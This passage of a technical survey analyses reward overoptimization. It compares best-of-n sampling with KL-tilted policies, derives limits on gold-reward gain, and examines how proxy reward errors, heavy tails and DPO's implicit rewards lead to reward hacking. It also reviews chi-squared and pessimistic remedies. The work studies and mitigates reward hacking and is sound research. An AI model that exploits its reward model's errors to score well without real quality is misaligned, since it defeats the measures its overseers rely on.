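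Balasundaram and Rameshwar showed that, for continuous scores, the match is exact only when the score has the form $r = b + c\log u$, with a maximum of $b$ and an exponential tail below it. Multiplying by $e^{\lambda r}$ then means multiplying by a power of $u$, as best-of-n does, so every $n$ has a matching $\lambda$.

### Long responses

The two methods also converge for long responses, whatever the distribution of scores for a single token. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved this under the simplifying assumptions that the model picks each token independently and that the reward of a response is the sum of its tokens' rewards. If the KL budget is $\Delta$ nats, the matching number of samples is $n = e^{\Delta}$. In their example, a model with three possible tokens writes ten-token responses, and best-of-3 and the tilted policy at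 1.1 nats use the three tokens in almost the same proportions.

Real language models don't choose tokens independently. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of previous tokens, with rewards that add up over neighboring contexts. A reward for avoiding repeated words might have this form, but one for making a correct argument wouldn't.

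Their theorem shows that the KL divergence between the two policies, divided by the length of the response, goes to zero, though the total divergence may not. The number of samples $n$ also has to grow exponentially with length. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token response has a KL budget of 10 nats, which requires an $n$ of about 22,000.

Another result by Yang and colleagues is more useful for a finite number of samples. If a policy stays within the tilted policy's KL budget and earns $\epsilon$ less reward, its KL divergence from the tilted policy is at most $\lambda\epsilon$. In the example with normally distributed scores, best-of-1,000 falls short by 0.20 standard deviations and $\lambda$ is 3.44, so the two policies are about 0.7 nats apart. This is small compared with the 5.9 nats between each policy and the reference policy, so both have moved in broadly the same direction.

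### The source of PPO's extra KL

In the 2022 gold-reward experiments, PPO used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward. The KL-regularized objective can't explain this, because its exact optimum would have used slightly less KL than best-of-n. Yang and colleagues also note that in practice best-of-n often gets more reward per nat of KL than policies trained by reinforcement learning, even though the optimum by definition does at least as well as any other method.

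The extra KL must therefore come from how PPO trains, for instance from the side effects of updating shared weights. The main PPO runs also had no KL penalty, so their objective did not favor reaching a given reward with less KL. The theory predicts that adding a penalty raises the proxy reward at a given KL, and it did in those experiments.

The tilted policy is optimal only with respect to the proxy reward, so its optimality doesn't imply any extra gold reward, and the KL-penalized runs produced none. Predicting gold reward requires assumptions about how the proxy differs from it.

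### A ceiling on the gain

KL limits how much gold reward any method can gain, even with a perfect proxy. Suppose that the gold rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The proof that Aouad and colleagues give starts from an inequality that holds for any policy $\pi$ and any function $f$ of the response for which the right-hand side is finite:

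$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] \;\le\; D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{f}\big]$$

This restates the optimality of the tilted policy. If $f$ is the reward and the KL penalty is one unit per nat, the last term is the maximum of reward minus KL.

Now let $f = t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the gold reward and $t$ is any positive number. For a normal distribution, the last term equals $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Writing $K$ for the KL divergence and dividing by $t$ gives

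$$\text{gain in gold reward} \;\le\; \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The bound holds for every $t$, so we can pick the one that makes it tightest, $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$. The result is

$$\text{gain in gold reward} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

A gain of one standard deviation therefore requires a KL divergence of at least 0.5 nats, a gain of two requires at least 2 nats, and a gain of four requires at least 8. Only a policy tilted by the gold reward achieves the maximum gain for a given KL divergence.

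On the usual plots, where the horizontal axis is $d = \sqrt{K}$, the ceiling is a straight line with slope $1.41\sigma$. This explains why gold reward at first rises in proportion to $d$. Fitted curves should stay below this line, but the PPO formula has an infinite slope at the origin, so it exceeds the ceiling near there. With the invented coefficients used earlier ($\alpha = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.2$) and $\sigma = 1$, it does so only below $d = 0.017$, which is much too close to the reference policy to matter in an experiment.

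A similar limit applies to rewards with a fixed range. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives it as $R_{\max}\sqrt{K/2}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward and 0 the lowest. This is the same formula with $\sigma$ replaced by half the range. At 2 nats the limit equals the whole range, so it gives no information at larger KL divergences.

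The upper bound keeps rising with KL, so it can't explain why gold reward falls. Applying the same argument to the negative of the reward gives a lower bound of $-\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. At 2 nats, the average gold reward could be anywhere from two standard deviations below its starting value to two above. Where it falls in that range depends on the proxy's errors.

### Independent noise

The mildest kind of error is independent, normally distributed noise, which causes regressional Goodhart. This noise shrinks gains in gold reward but doesn't reverse them. If $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy and gold reward, the tilted policy raises gold reward by $\rho\,\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

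The table shows the gains for best-of-1,000, in standard deviations of gold reward:

| Variance of the noise | Correlation ρ | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| Equal to that of gold | 0.71 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| Four times that of gold | 0.45 | 7.25 | 1.45 |

In the last row, four-fifths of the apparent gain is error, but the gold reward is well above its starting value and would rise further with more samples.

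Khalaf and colleagues compare overoptimization to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. The comparison fits the gap between proxy and gold reward in this table, but overestimation alone doesn't mean that gold reward falls as n grows. The response selected from 1,000 samples is worse than its proxy score suggests, but still better on average than the one selected from 100.

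Whether gold reward declines depends on $g(u)$, the average gold reward of responses at percentile $u$ of the proxy. Raising $n$ or $\lambda$ always shifts probability toward higher percentiles, so under either method, further optimization can reduce gold reward only if $g$ decreases somewhere in the range, meaning that higher-scoring responses there are worse on average. The top of the range matters most because optimization concentrates probability there.

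### Errors among the top scorers

One example is $g(u) = u - u^{49}$. The second term is tiny for most responses, so even at the 90th percentile the average gold reward is 0.89, almost the same as the percentile. It peaks at the 92nd percentile, drops to 0.38 at the 99th, and reaches 0 at the very top. The proxy is therefore a good guide to quality except among the responses it scores highest.

Under best-of-n, the average of $u^k$ is $n/(n+k)$, so the expected gold reward is

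$$\frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{n}{n+49}$$

| n | KL (nats) | Average percentile on the proxy | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 7 | 1.09 | 0.875 | 0.75 (peak) |
| 20 | 2.05 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.999 | 0.05 |

The proxy percentile rises throughout the table, while the gold reward peaks at seven samples and is well below its starting value by 100 samples. The tilted policy behaves almost identically if the scores are evenly spread. Its gold reward peaks at 0.74, at a KL of about 1.1 nats, and also falls to 0.32 when its average percentile is 0.99. The shape of the reward error causes the fall under both methods.

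An ordinary accuracy test would hardly detect this error. If every response's gold reward were $g(u)$, the proxy would still rank about 96% of random pairs correctly, because few random pairs include a response from the very top. This is one way a reward model with excellent test accuracy can fail under heavy optimization.

As $\lambda$ increases, the tilted policy's expected gold reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance of proxy and gold reward among the responses it currently produces, so gold reward peaks when that covariance reaches zero. Khalaf and colleagues derive a similar condition for soft best-of-n, which draws $n$ responses and picks one at random with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$. The condition fits the loss of accuracy that experimenters have measured on policies' own responses during online training.

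### Four curve shapes

Khalaf and colleagues describe four possible curves for gold reward as optimization increases:

| Average gold reward from low to high proxy scores | Gold reward under further optimization | Their name for it |
|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Rises throughout | Monotonic improvement |
| Rises, then falls | Rises, then falls | Reward hacking |
| Falls, then rises | Falls, then rises | Reward grokking |
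| Falls throughout | Falls throughout | Immediate decline |

The second row needs a qualification because the peak of the curve can lie below $n = 1$ if gold reward starts to fall at a low percentile. In that case, even best-of-2 is worse than a single sample.

Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that gold reward under best-of-n or Best-of-Poisson has at most one peak or trough for any bounded true reward, but this is too broad. Let $g(u) = 1 + u - 2u^{10} + 2u^{1000}$, so that the proxy overrates many high-scoring responses but ranks the very best ones correctly. Under best-of-n, expected gold reward peaks at 1.34 at $n = 2$, falls to 0.35 near $n = 95$, and then climbs toward 2. Their proposed test uses only the slope of $g$ at the two ends, so it would classify this case as monotonic improvement. The theorem holds when $g$ has only one peak or trough, as in $u - u^{49}$.

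This matters for HedgeTune, the paper's method for choosing $n$ or $\lambda$. It estimates $g$ from a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores, then solves for the point where the gold-reward curve is flat. If there are several such points, it could return the wrong one. It also needs the true scores, perhaps from a stronger and more expensive judge.

Single peaks were common in the experiments. HedgeTune located the peak in a synthetic test in which Khalaf and colleagues had corrupted the proxy's highest scores. They also reused Coste and colleagues' setup, with proxies of 44 million parameters and 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. With a quarter of the training labels flipped, gold reward under best-of-n rose and then fell in some runs, and an ordinary search over settings could find a good value of $n$. In other runs the proxy's scores conflicted with the gold model's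 from the start, and the best choice was not to optimize. Soft best-of-n with a well-chosen $\lambda$ could stay near the peak even at large $n$. Aminian and colleagues likewise find in their analysis that such smoothing helps mainly when the proxy is poor.

### Reward error and the number of samples

A developer rarely knows $g$, but may have an estimate of the proxy's average error. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines what guarantees follow from that average. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the mean squared difference between proxy and true reward on the reference policy's responses. Best-of-n can return a response only if it appears among the $n$ draws, so it multiplies the probability of any response by at most $n$. The mean squared error on the responses it returns is therefore at most $n\varepsilon^2$, and the average absolute error is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$.

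With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the average error is guaranteed to be at most 0.2 at $n = 16$ and 0.5 at $n = 100$. At $n = 400$ the bound is 1, the full range of the reward, so it no longer restricts the error.

Their bound on regret, the shortfall in true reward relative to some good comparison policy, has two terms. Up to constant factors, and once $n$ is large enough, it is

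$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C\,\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

Here the coverage $C$ is the ratio of a response's probability under the comparison policy to its probability under the reference policy, averaged over the comparison policy's responses. For example, $C$ is 20 if the comparison policy returns only the best 5% of the reference policy's responses, in the same relative proportions. As $n$ grows, the first term shrinks because the draws are more likely to include a good response, while the second grows because they are also more likely to include a badly overrated one.

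Huang and colleagues also proved that the second term is unavoidable in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, for example, the proxy could be perfect on 99% of responses and overrate the other 1% by 0.5. A hundred draws would then include at least one overrated response 63% of the time. However, the worst case is different for each $n$, so the theorem doesn't imply that regret under any one reward model keeps growing with $\sqrt n$. In this example, the error can't lower the true reward of the selected response by more than 0.5, however many samples we draw.

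Even with the best choice of $n$, best-of-n can guarantee only a regret proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best possible algorithm achieves $\varepsilon$. Ignoring constants, an error of $\varepsilon = 0.001$ would give a regret of 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001 for the better algorithm. Best-of-n falls short because raising $n$ finds better candidates but also weakens the restraint on exploiting errors.

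### A chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues' remedy replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared change in probability ratios and so charges much more for large ratios. The exact optimum becomes

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\max\left\{0,\; \frac{\hat r(x,y) - c}{\beta}\right\}$$

where $\hat r$ is the proxy reward and $c$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A response's probability now grows linearly with its score instead of exponentially. Suppose that almost all responses score 0, a rare one scores 1, and $\beta = 0.1$. The chi-squared penalty lets the rare response become about 11 times likelier, while the KL penalty lets it become about 22,000 times likelier. Huang and colleagues also point out that a KL-tilted policy can fail to match the best guarantee at any value of $\beta$.

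The algorithm approximates the chi-squared optimum at inference time by drawing responses from the reference policy and accepting each with a probability that depends on its score. Because $\beta$ sets the strength of regularization independently of the number of samples, drawing more samples improves the approximation without weakening the guarantee.

They tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with the small language model Phi-3-Mini and four reward models. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the reference policy, in percent, with a budget of 8,192 samples and the best $\beta$ for each reward model:

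| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Chi-squared method |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama, 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The margins of error are about 1 point. The remedy clearly helped with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the strongest two. Huang and colleagues expected a small advantage on these tasks because answers are simply right or wrong. Every correct answer is then equally good, and the theory predicts that best-of-n is close to optimal if $n$ is well chosen. They expect a larger gap on tasks such as judging the quality of a proof, but they haven't tested such tasks.

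Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that the chi-squared method is too conservative because its penalty limits how far the whole distribution may move, even where the reward model is reliable. Their alternative keeps best-of-n but lowers the score of each response that looks unfamiliar. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary responses, then use its prediction error to measure how unfamiliar a response is.

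With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the OASST reward model, accuracy on GSM8K under plain best-of-n peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at $n = 512$. With the adjusted scores, which subtract a penalty from the reward, it peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, plain best-of-n fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The adjusted scores ended at 11.0%, while ignoring the reward model and selecting the most familiar response ended at 22.1%. On these tasks, selecting by the reward model at large $n$ did more harm than good, and the penalty only partly corrected this.

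### Heavy-tailed errors

All these guarantees need some limit on how large the errors can be. *Catastrophic Goodhart* examines heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Its main theorem is that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy may have no better true quality than the reference policy.

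The construction puts a little extra probability on extreme scores. Suppose that under the reference policy a response scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a million responses and average 2,000. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises the average proxy reward by about 20, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats from the reference policy. A policy that produces scores above a million once in 100,000 responses raises the average by the same amount with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats. If scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 20 would require 200 nats.

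A KL penalty gives no protection in this case, because the harmful policy is closer to the reference policy than most useful policies are. However, the theorem shows only that such policies exist, not that training would find them. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only the responses it samples, so it is unlikely to reinforce one that appears once in a trillion samples.

Heavy tails can also make gold reward fall when the noise is independent of quality. A moderately high score is still evidence of a good response, but an extreme score is nearly all error, so it is no longer evidence of quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves, under slightly stronger conditions, that the average quality of responses above a score threshold returns to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises. The policy loses its gain in quality but doesn't become worse than the reference policy.

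If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the tilted policy's true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Light tails and independence are both necessary for this guarantee. In the example $u - u^{49}$, rewards are bounded and therefore have no heavy tail, but gold reward still ends near zero because the largest errors fall on the highest-scoring responses.

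The two actual reward models tested in the paper, a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling, looked light-tailed. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normal. The OpenAssistant model's scores for random strings of tokens were also roughly normal, but Starling's were harder to classify.

Sampling seldom reaches the extreme tail, so the team also searched for token sequences with unusually high Starling scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but was extremely improbable under the Llama model. Producing it 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02 and require a KL divergence of 13.4 nats. Best-of-n reaches the same KL divergence with about 1.7 million samples.

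The researchers infer that the errors are probably light-tailed too, but evidence from two small reward models can't establish this for others. The independence condition is more doubtful, because the researchers expect real errors to depend on quality. Light tails alone therefore don't explain why KL-regularized training works as well as it does.

### Rare responses at equal KL

Two policies with the same KL can differ greatly in how often they produce rare responses. KL averages the logarithm of the change in probability, so a policy can make a few responses many orders of magnitude more likely while its KL stays moderate. Best-of-1,000 has a KL of 5.9 nats and can't make any response more than 1,000 times more likely. Another policy with the same KL could put 10% of its probability on a single response that the reference policy would produce about once in $10^{27}$ attempts. Best-of-1,000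 would return that response at most once in $10^{24}$ attempts.

The tilted policy shows a milder version of this difference without any special construction. When scores are normally distributed and the KL is 5.9 nats, 2.3% of its responses score more than 5.4 standard deviations above the reference average, compared with at most 0.003% for best-of-1,000. The tilted policy produces such high-scoring responses more than 800 times as often, although its average score is only slightly higher.

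If the reward model's worst errors are on text that the reference policy almost never writes, best-of-n mostly avoids them at practical values of $n$. Reinforcement learning can still reach them, because an update that makes one repetitive sentence slightly more likely also makes the next repetition more likely. After many rounds, the policy can routinely write text that would not appear in any feasible number of samples from the reference policy.

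The same limit applies to best-of-n. If the reference policy produces a correct solution once in a billion attempts, best-of-1,000 returns one at most once in a million runs, even with a perfect reward model.

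## Mathematical analysis of direct preference methods

A policy trained with DPO has no separate reward model because the policy itself defines an implicit reward. This reward assigns a value to every response, including those absent from the preference data. In best-of-n and PPO, an error in the reward model does harm only if the optimizer finds a response that the reward model scores too highly. In a direct method, the policy already gives too much probability to any unseen response whose implicit reward is too high.

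### Many policies with the same loss

Direct losses such as DPO and IPO depend only on $\rho_\theta$, the difference between the log-ratios of two recorded responses. If training lowers both log-probabilities by the same amount, the loss doesn't change, but other responses become more likely.

Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that has three possible responses, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$. The data contains two contradictory labels, one preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ and one the reverse. If the reference policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability, the DPO loss is smallest when the trained policy does too. The policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) therefore minimizes the loss, but so does (0.001, 0.001, 0.998), which almost always produces $y_3$, a response that appears in neither comparison. The policy (0, 0, 1) is a limiting case, because the loss contains logarithms of the first two probabilities.

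Ordinary disagreement among raters has the same effect. If 80% of raters prefer $y_1$ and $\beta = 1$, the best fit makes $y_1$ four times as likely as $y_2$. The policies (0.8, 0.2, 0), (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) and (0.004, 0.001, 0.995) all have this ratio, so they fit the labels equally well.

The general proposition represents each comparison as a row of a matrix $Q$, with +1 for the preferred response, −1 for the rejected one and 0 for all others. There are infinitely many minima that put probability on responses outside the data if two conditions hold:

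- Some nonzero change to the log-probabilities of recorded responses leaves every recorded difference unchanged. (In the paper's terms, the null space of $Q$ overlaps with the span of the recorded responses.)
- Every prompt has at least one possible response that the data doesn't contain.

Any dataset of response pairs meets the first condition, because lowering the log-probabilities of all recorded responses to a prompt by the same amount preserves every difference between them. Rafailov and colleagues consider the condition harder to meet and offer conflicting labels as one way to meet it. Conflicting labels matter for another reason, which is that without them DPO's logistic loss has no minimum at any finite gap, so there would be no minima to compare.

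### Where the probability goes

The proposition shows that bad minima exist, but not that training reaches them. If each response had its own adjustable score, and probabilities were proportional to the exponentials of the scores, a DPO step on the pair would raise the score of $y_1$, lower that of $y_2$ by the same amount and leave that of $y_3$ unchanged. Starting from equal probabilities, the policy would reach the four-to-one ratio at (0.57, 0.14, 0.29), so the probability of the unseen response $y_3$ would fall slightly, from 0.33 to 0.29.

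However, the result depends on the starting probabilities. From (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the same change in scores gives (0.29, 0.57, 0.14). When the rejected response starts out very likely, it loses more probability than the preferred response gains, and the rest goes to $y_3$. With many unseen responses, those that were already likely would gain the most. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a theorem about a single DPO update.

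Direct preference training can lower the probability of the preferred response because language models share weights among responses. If each response had a separate score, the preferred response's probability would always rise. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) trained models on a single prompt with single-token responses, and the preferred token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 in every run, so the effect does not require long responses or conflicting examples. When the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings, probability often moved to tokens with the opposite meaning.

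The same drift appears in ordinary training. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the two responses in each pair gradually declined under DPO. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first epoch kept becoming less likely in each of the next three. The paper's alternative, SquaredPO, strengthens the restraint on a preferred response as its probability falls, and it reduced the figure to 4.21%.

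The tree experiment described earlier used an under-constrained loss to train a small recurrent network with shared weights. Probability collected on a few of the unseen paths instead of spreading evenly over them. The trends were similar at $\beta$ = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, so a larger $\beta$ didn't solve the problem.

### Unscored and wrongly scored responses

A separate reward model trained on the three-response data would have the same gap. Changing its score for $y_3$ wouldn't affect its training loss, so the score would depend on how the network generalizes. The difference is that PPO uses the reward model to score $y_3$ whenever the policy samples it, so a score that is too high makes the response more common and a low enough score makes it rarer.

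In offline DPO, nothing scores $y_3$ during training, and its probability changes only as a side effect of fitting other responses. This drift can shift probability toward good or bad responses, whereas PPO systematically favors responses that the reward model overrates. Online training can correct the drift.

Rafailov and colleagues also suggest that DPO relies on estimates for unseen text one token at a time. For the tilted policy, the value of a partial response depends on the values $q$ of all possible next tokens:

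$$V = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{q/\beta}\big]$$

Suppose the tokens that the data covers have a value of 1, and the model wrongly assigns a value of 3 to an unseen token with a reference probability of 1%. The partial response is then worth 1.06 at $\beta = 1$ but 2.54 at $\beta = 0.1$. With a small $\beta$, one mistaken estimate can inflate the values of all the partial responses leading up to it. This would help explain why policies with a small $\beta$ decline more, but the paper doesn't test the mechanism separately.

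### A chi-squared term in DPO

The chi-squared penalty used to select responses in best-of-n can also restrain offline training. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that a KL penalty is too weak when the reward comes from a fixed dataset. If the learned reward has a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference policy's responses, its average error on the responses of another policy $\pi$ can be as large as about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, where $C$ is again the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over $\pi$'s responses.

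The chi-squared divergence measures $C$ directly, but KL can stay small even when $C$ increases greatly. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a policy with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats from the reference policy has a $C$ of about 101. The reward error on its responses could therefore be ten times as large as on the reference policy's responses.

Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. With $z = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, it replaces

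$$\beta \log z \quad\text{with}\quad \beta\,(z + \log z)$$

It also clips the resulting difference between the two responses. The added $z$ implements the chi-squared penalty, and keeping the logarithm ensures that every probability stays above zero, which the DPO derivation requires. At the exact optimum, a response can become at most roughly $1 + R_{\max}/\beta$ times as likely as under the reference policy, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of the reward. With the KL penalty alone, this limit grows exponentially with $R_{\max}/\beta$.

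An example from the paper shows the difference. A safe response has a reward of 0.5 and a reference probability of one half. Two rare responses have reference probabilities of $1/(2n)$ each, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. One rare response has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which is which. The remaining responses have a reward of 0. With $n = 100$, there is a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. Both hypotheses then fit equally well, and the learner may choose the wrong one. If it does, the exact solutions are:

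| β | Probability of the overrated response, DPO | True reward, DPO | Probability of the overrated response, χPO | True reward, χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.42 | 1.7% | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.20 | 2.9% | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 0.00 | 5.1% | 0.47 |

The reference policy's average reward is 0.26, so DPO lowers the average reward at the two smaller values of $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO also reduces the probability of the safe response from 50% to 40%, while χPO raises it to 93%. Preferred responses can therefore become less likely even with exact optimization.

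At $\beta = 0.2$, DPO does slightly better than χPO, which stays closer to the reference policy. This small example therefore doesn't rule out that DPO can work with a well-chosen $\beta$. The paper's appendix gives a more elaborate construction in which DPO does poorly at every $\beta$. A popular alternative that adds a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO fails there too.

### What the chi-squared guarantee assumes

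With a suitable $\beta$, χPO's shortfall in true reward relative to a comparison policy is at most proportional to $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is the coverage of that comparison policy alone, so the data needn't cover every policy the model could represent. The corresponding guarantee for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy, which may be one that nobody would want. χPO's bound also contains a factor of $e^{2R_{\max}}$, about 22,000 for a reward range of 5, so it describes how the shortfall scales but doesn't give developers a usable dataset size.

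The guarantee assumes that both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the network can represent the exact optimum. It also assumes that differences between implicit rewards are bounded across all possible responses. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences can be cyclic, which Bradley-Terry rules out, no algorithm can achieve this kind of guarantee from coverage of a single good policy.

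The theorem depends heavily on these assumptions, because the new loss still ignores responses outside the data. In the three-response example, (0.001, 0.001, 0.998) also minimizes χPO's loss. The theorem avoids this problem because a response missing from a large sample of the reference policy's output is probably rare, and the limit on implicit rewards prevents a rare response from gaining much probability. But the clipping in the loss applies only to recorded pairs, so it doesn't enforce that limit on missing responses, where it is most needed.

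Huang and colleagues tested χPO on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates at the end of training, averaged over three runs:

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting of one epoch and $\beta = 0.05$, the methods performed about equally well. χPO's main benefit was that it degraded less with long training and a small $\beta$, though it also lost 8.5 points by the fourth epoch at $\beta = 0.05$. It stayed closer to the reference policy at the same $\beta$, so the comparison doesn't show which method does better at the same distance from that policy. The summaries in the dataset also didn't come from the Pythia reference policy, so the theorem doesn't apply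 to the experiment.

### Pessimism with an unknown data source

Developers often train on responses from other companies' models and can't calculate how likely those models were to write them. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) presents PEPO, a method designed for this situation. Like χPO, PEPO is pessimistic, meaning that it avoids responses whose quality the data leaves uncertain. For explicit reward models, pessimism means lowering uncertain scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that the three ensemble rules tested by Coste and colleagues can all be derived from one formula of this kind.

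PEPO splits the preference data into parts and trains a slightly more cautious version of DPO on each. It then adjusts the resulting policies' probabilities for each prompt and gives each response a weight equal to its lowest adjusted probability. If three policies give a response adjusted probabilities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.01, its weight is 0.01. An error in one policy therefore can't make a response common unless the other policies share it.

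To sample from the combined policy, PEPO draws a response from one policy and accepts it with probability equal to the response's weight divided by that policy's adjusted probability for it. In the example, a draw from the first policy would be accepted about 3% of the time. Generation is slow when the policies disagree, so the main experiments use a faster approximation that combines probabilities token by token.

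PEPO's guarantee also depends only on how well the data covers the comparison policy, and it doesn't require knowing the data's source. However, it applies only to the tabular setting, in which the model learns about each prompt and response separately. The bound on the shortfall grows in proportion to the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so the bound is too large to be useful for language models. Barla and colleagues leave open whether a DPO-like method can have such a guarantee for general policies when the data's source is unknown.

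The experiments are more encouraging. On models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then dropped, while PEPO's rose and leveled off once the ensemble had two or three members. The table gives win rates against the initial model on AlpacaEval 2, each at the method's best epoch:

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
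| Mistral, 7 billion | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The training responses came from a mixture of models, including GPT-4, so the guarantees of the other two methods didn't apply. PEPO's advantage may partly come from using several policies at generation time. These policies all start from the same model, so they may extrapolate in the same wrong direction, as reward model ensembles can.

### When reward-model training does better

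Even with unlimited data, DPO and two-stage training with a reward model can produce different policies. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare them under exact optimization, with infinitely many comparisons of the reference policy's responses. They judge each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty. The outcome depends on whether the reward model can represent the true reward and whether the policy network can represent the tilted policy for that reward:

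| Reward model | Policy network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | Both reach the optimum |
| Adequate | Too limited | Reward-model training does at least as well, sometimes better |
| Too limited | Adequate | DPO does at least as well, sometimes better |
| Too limited | Too limited | Equal if both can represent the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

An invented example shows why reward-model training has an advantage when the policy is limited. Two prompts are equally common, and each has two responses, A and B. The reference policy chooses each response half the time, and $\beta = 1$. Response B always has a reward of 0, while A has a reward of 4 on one prompt and −1 on the other. The limited policy must choose A with the same probability on both prompts.

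Reinforcement learning on the true rewards uses A's average reward of 1.5 and produces a policy that chooses A 82% of the time. DPO instead fits how often raters prefer A, which is 98% on one prompt and 27% on the other, and its policy chooses A 63% of the time. After the KL penalty, the reinforcement learning policy earns a reward of 1.01 and the DPO policy earns 0.91. Preference rates can't exceed 100%, so DPO gives too little weight to A's large advantage on the first prompt.

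Online DPO doesn't necessarily close this gap, and Shi and colleagues give an example where it fails even with a specially designed sampling method. But when both networks are limited in the same way, online DPO can outperform both offline DPO and reward-model training. New comparisons allow it to fit the reward on responses the current policy is likely to produce, while the reward model in this analysis is trained only on the reference policy's responses.

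When the reward model is too limited, DPO does better because it fits the policy directly to the preferences and avoids the reward model's errors. Shi and colleagues expect that when the policy and reward model are the same size, the policy will more often be the weaker of the two. A reward model only has to judge a complete response, while a DPO policy must also encode, at each token, how the reference policy is likely to continue.

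Their finite-data result supports the same conclusion in a narrower setting. They study two-token responses with a linear reward that depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. Fitting a reward model by searching for the best small set of features can achieve an error of about $k\log d/n$, whereas no estimator for DPO can achieve an error below about $d/n$ once $n$ is at least of order $d^2$. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 10$, this is a fourteenfold difference, ignoring constants.

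The advantage depends on that search, which is generally impractical with many features. For a more practical estimator, the paper proves only an error of about $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. At the sample sizes where DPO's lower limit applies, this error is larger than $d/n$, so the theorem doesn't establish an advantage for the practical version.

Shi and colleagues tested the theory on a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model. They weakened the policy by freezing half its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. As predicted, training with a reward model beat online DPO when only the policy was weak, and online DPO did better when only the reward model was weak. The results support the direction of the theory in small models, but developers can't easily tell which case applies to their own models.

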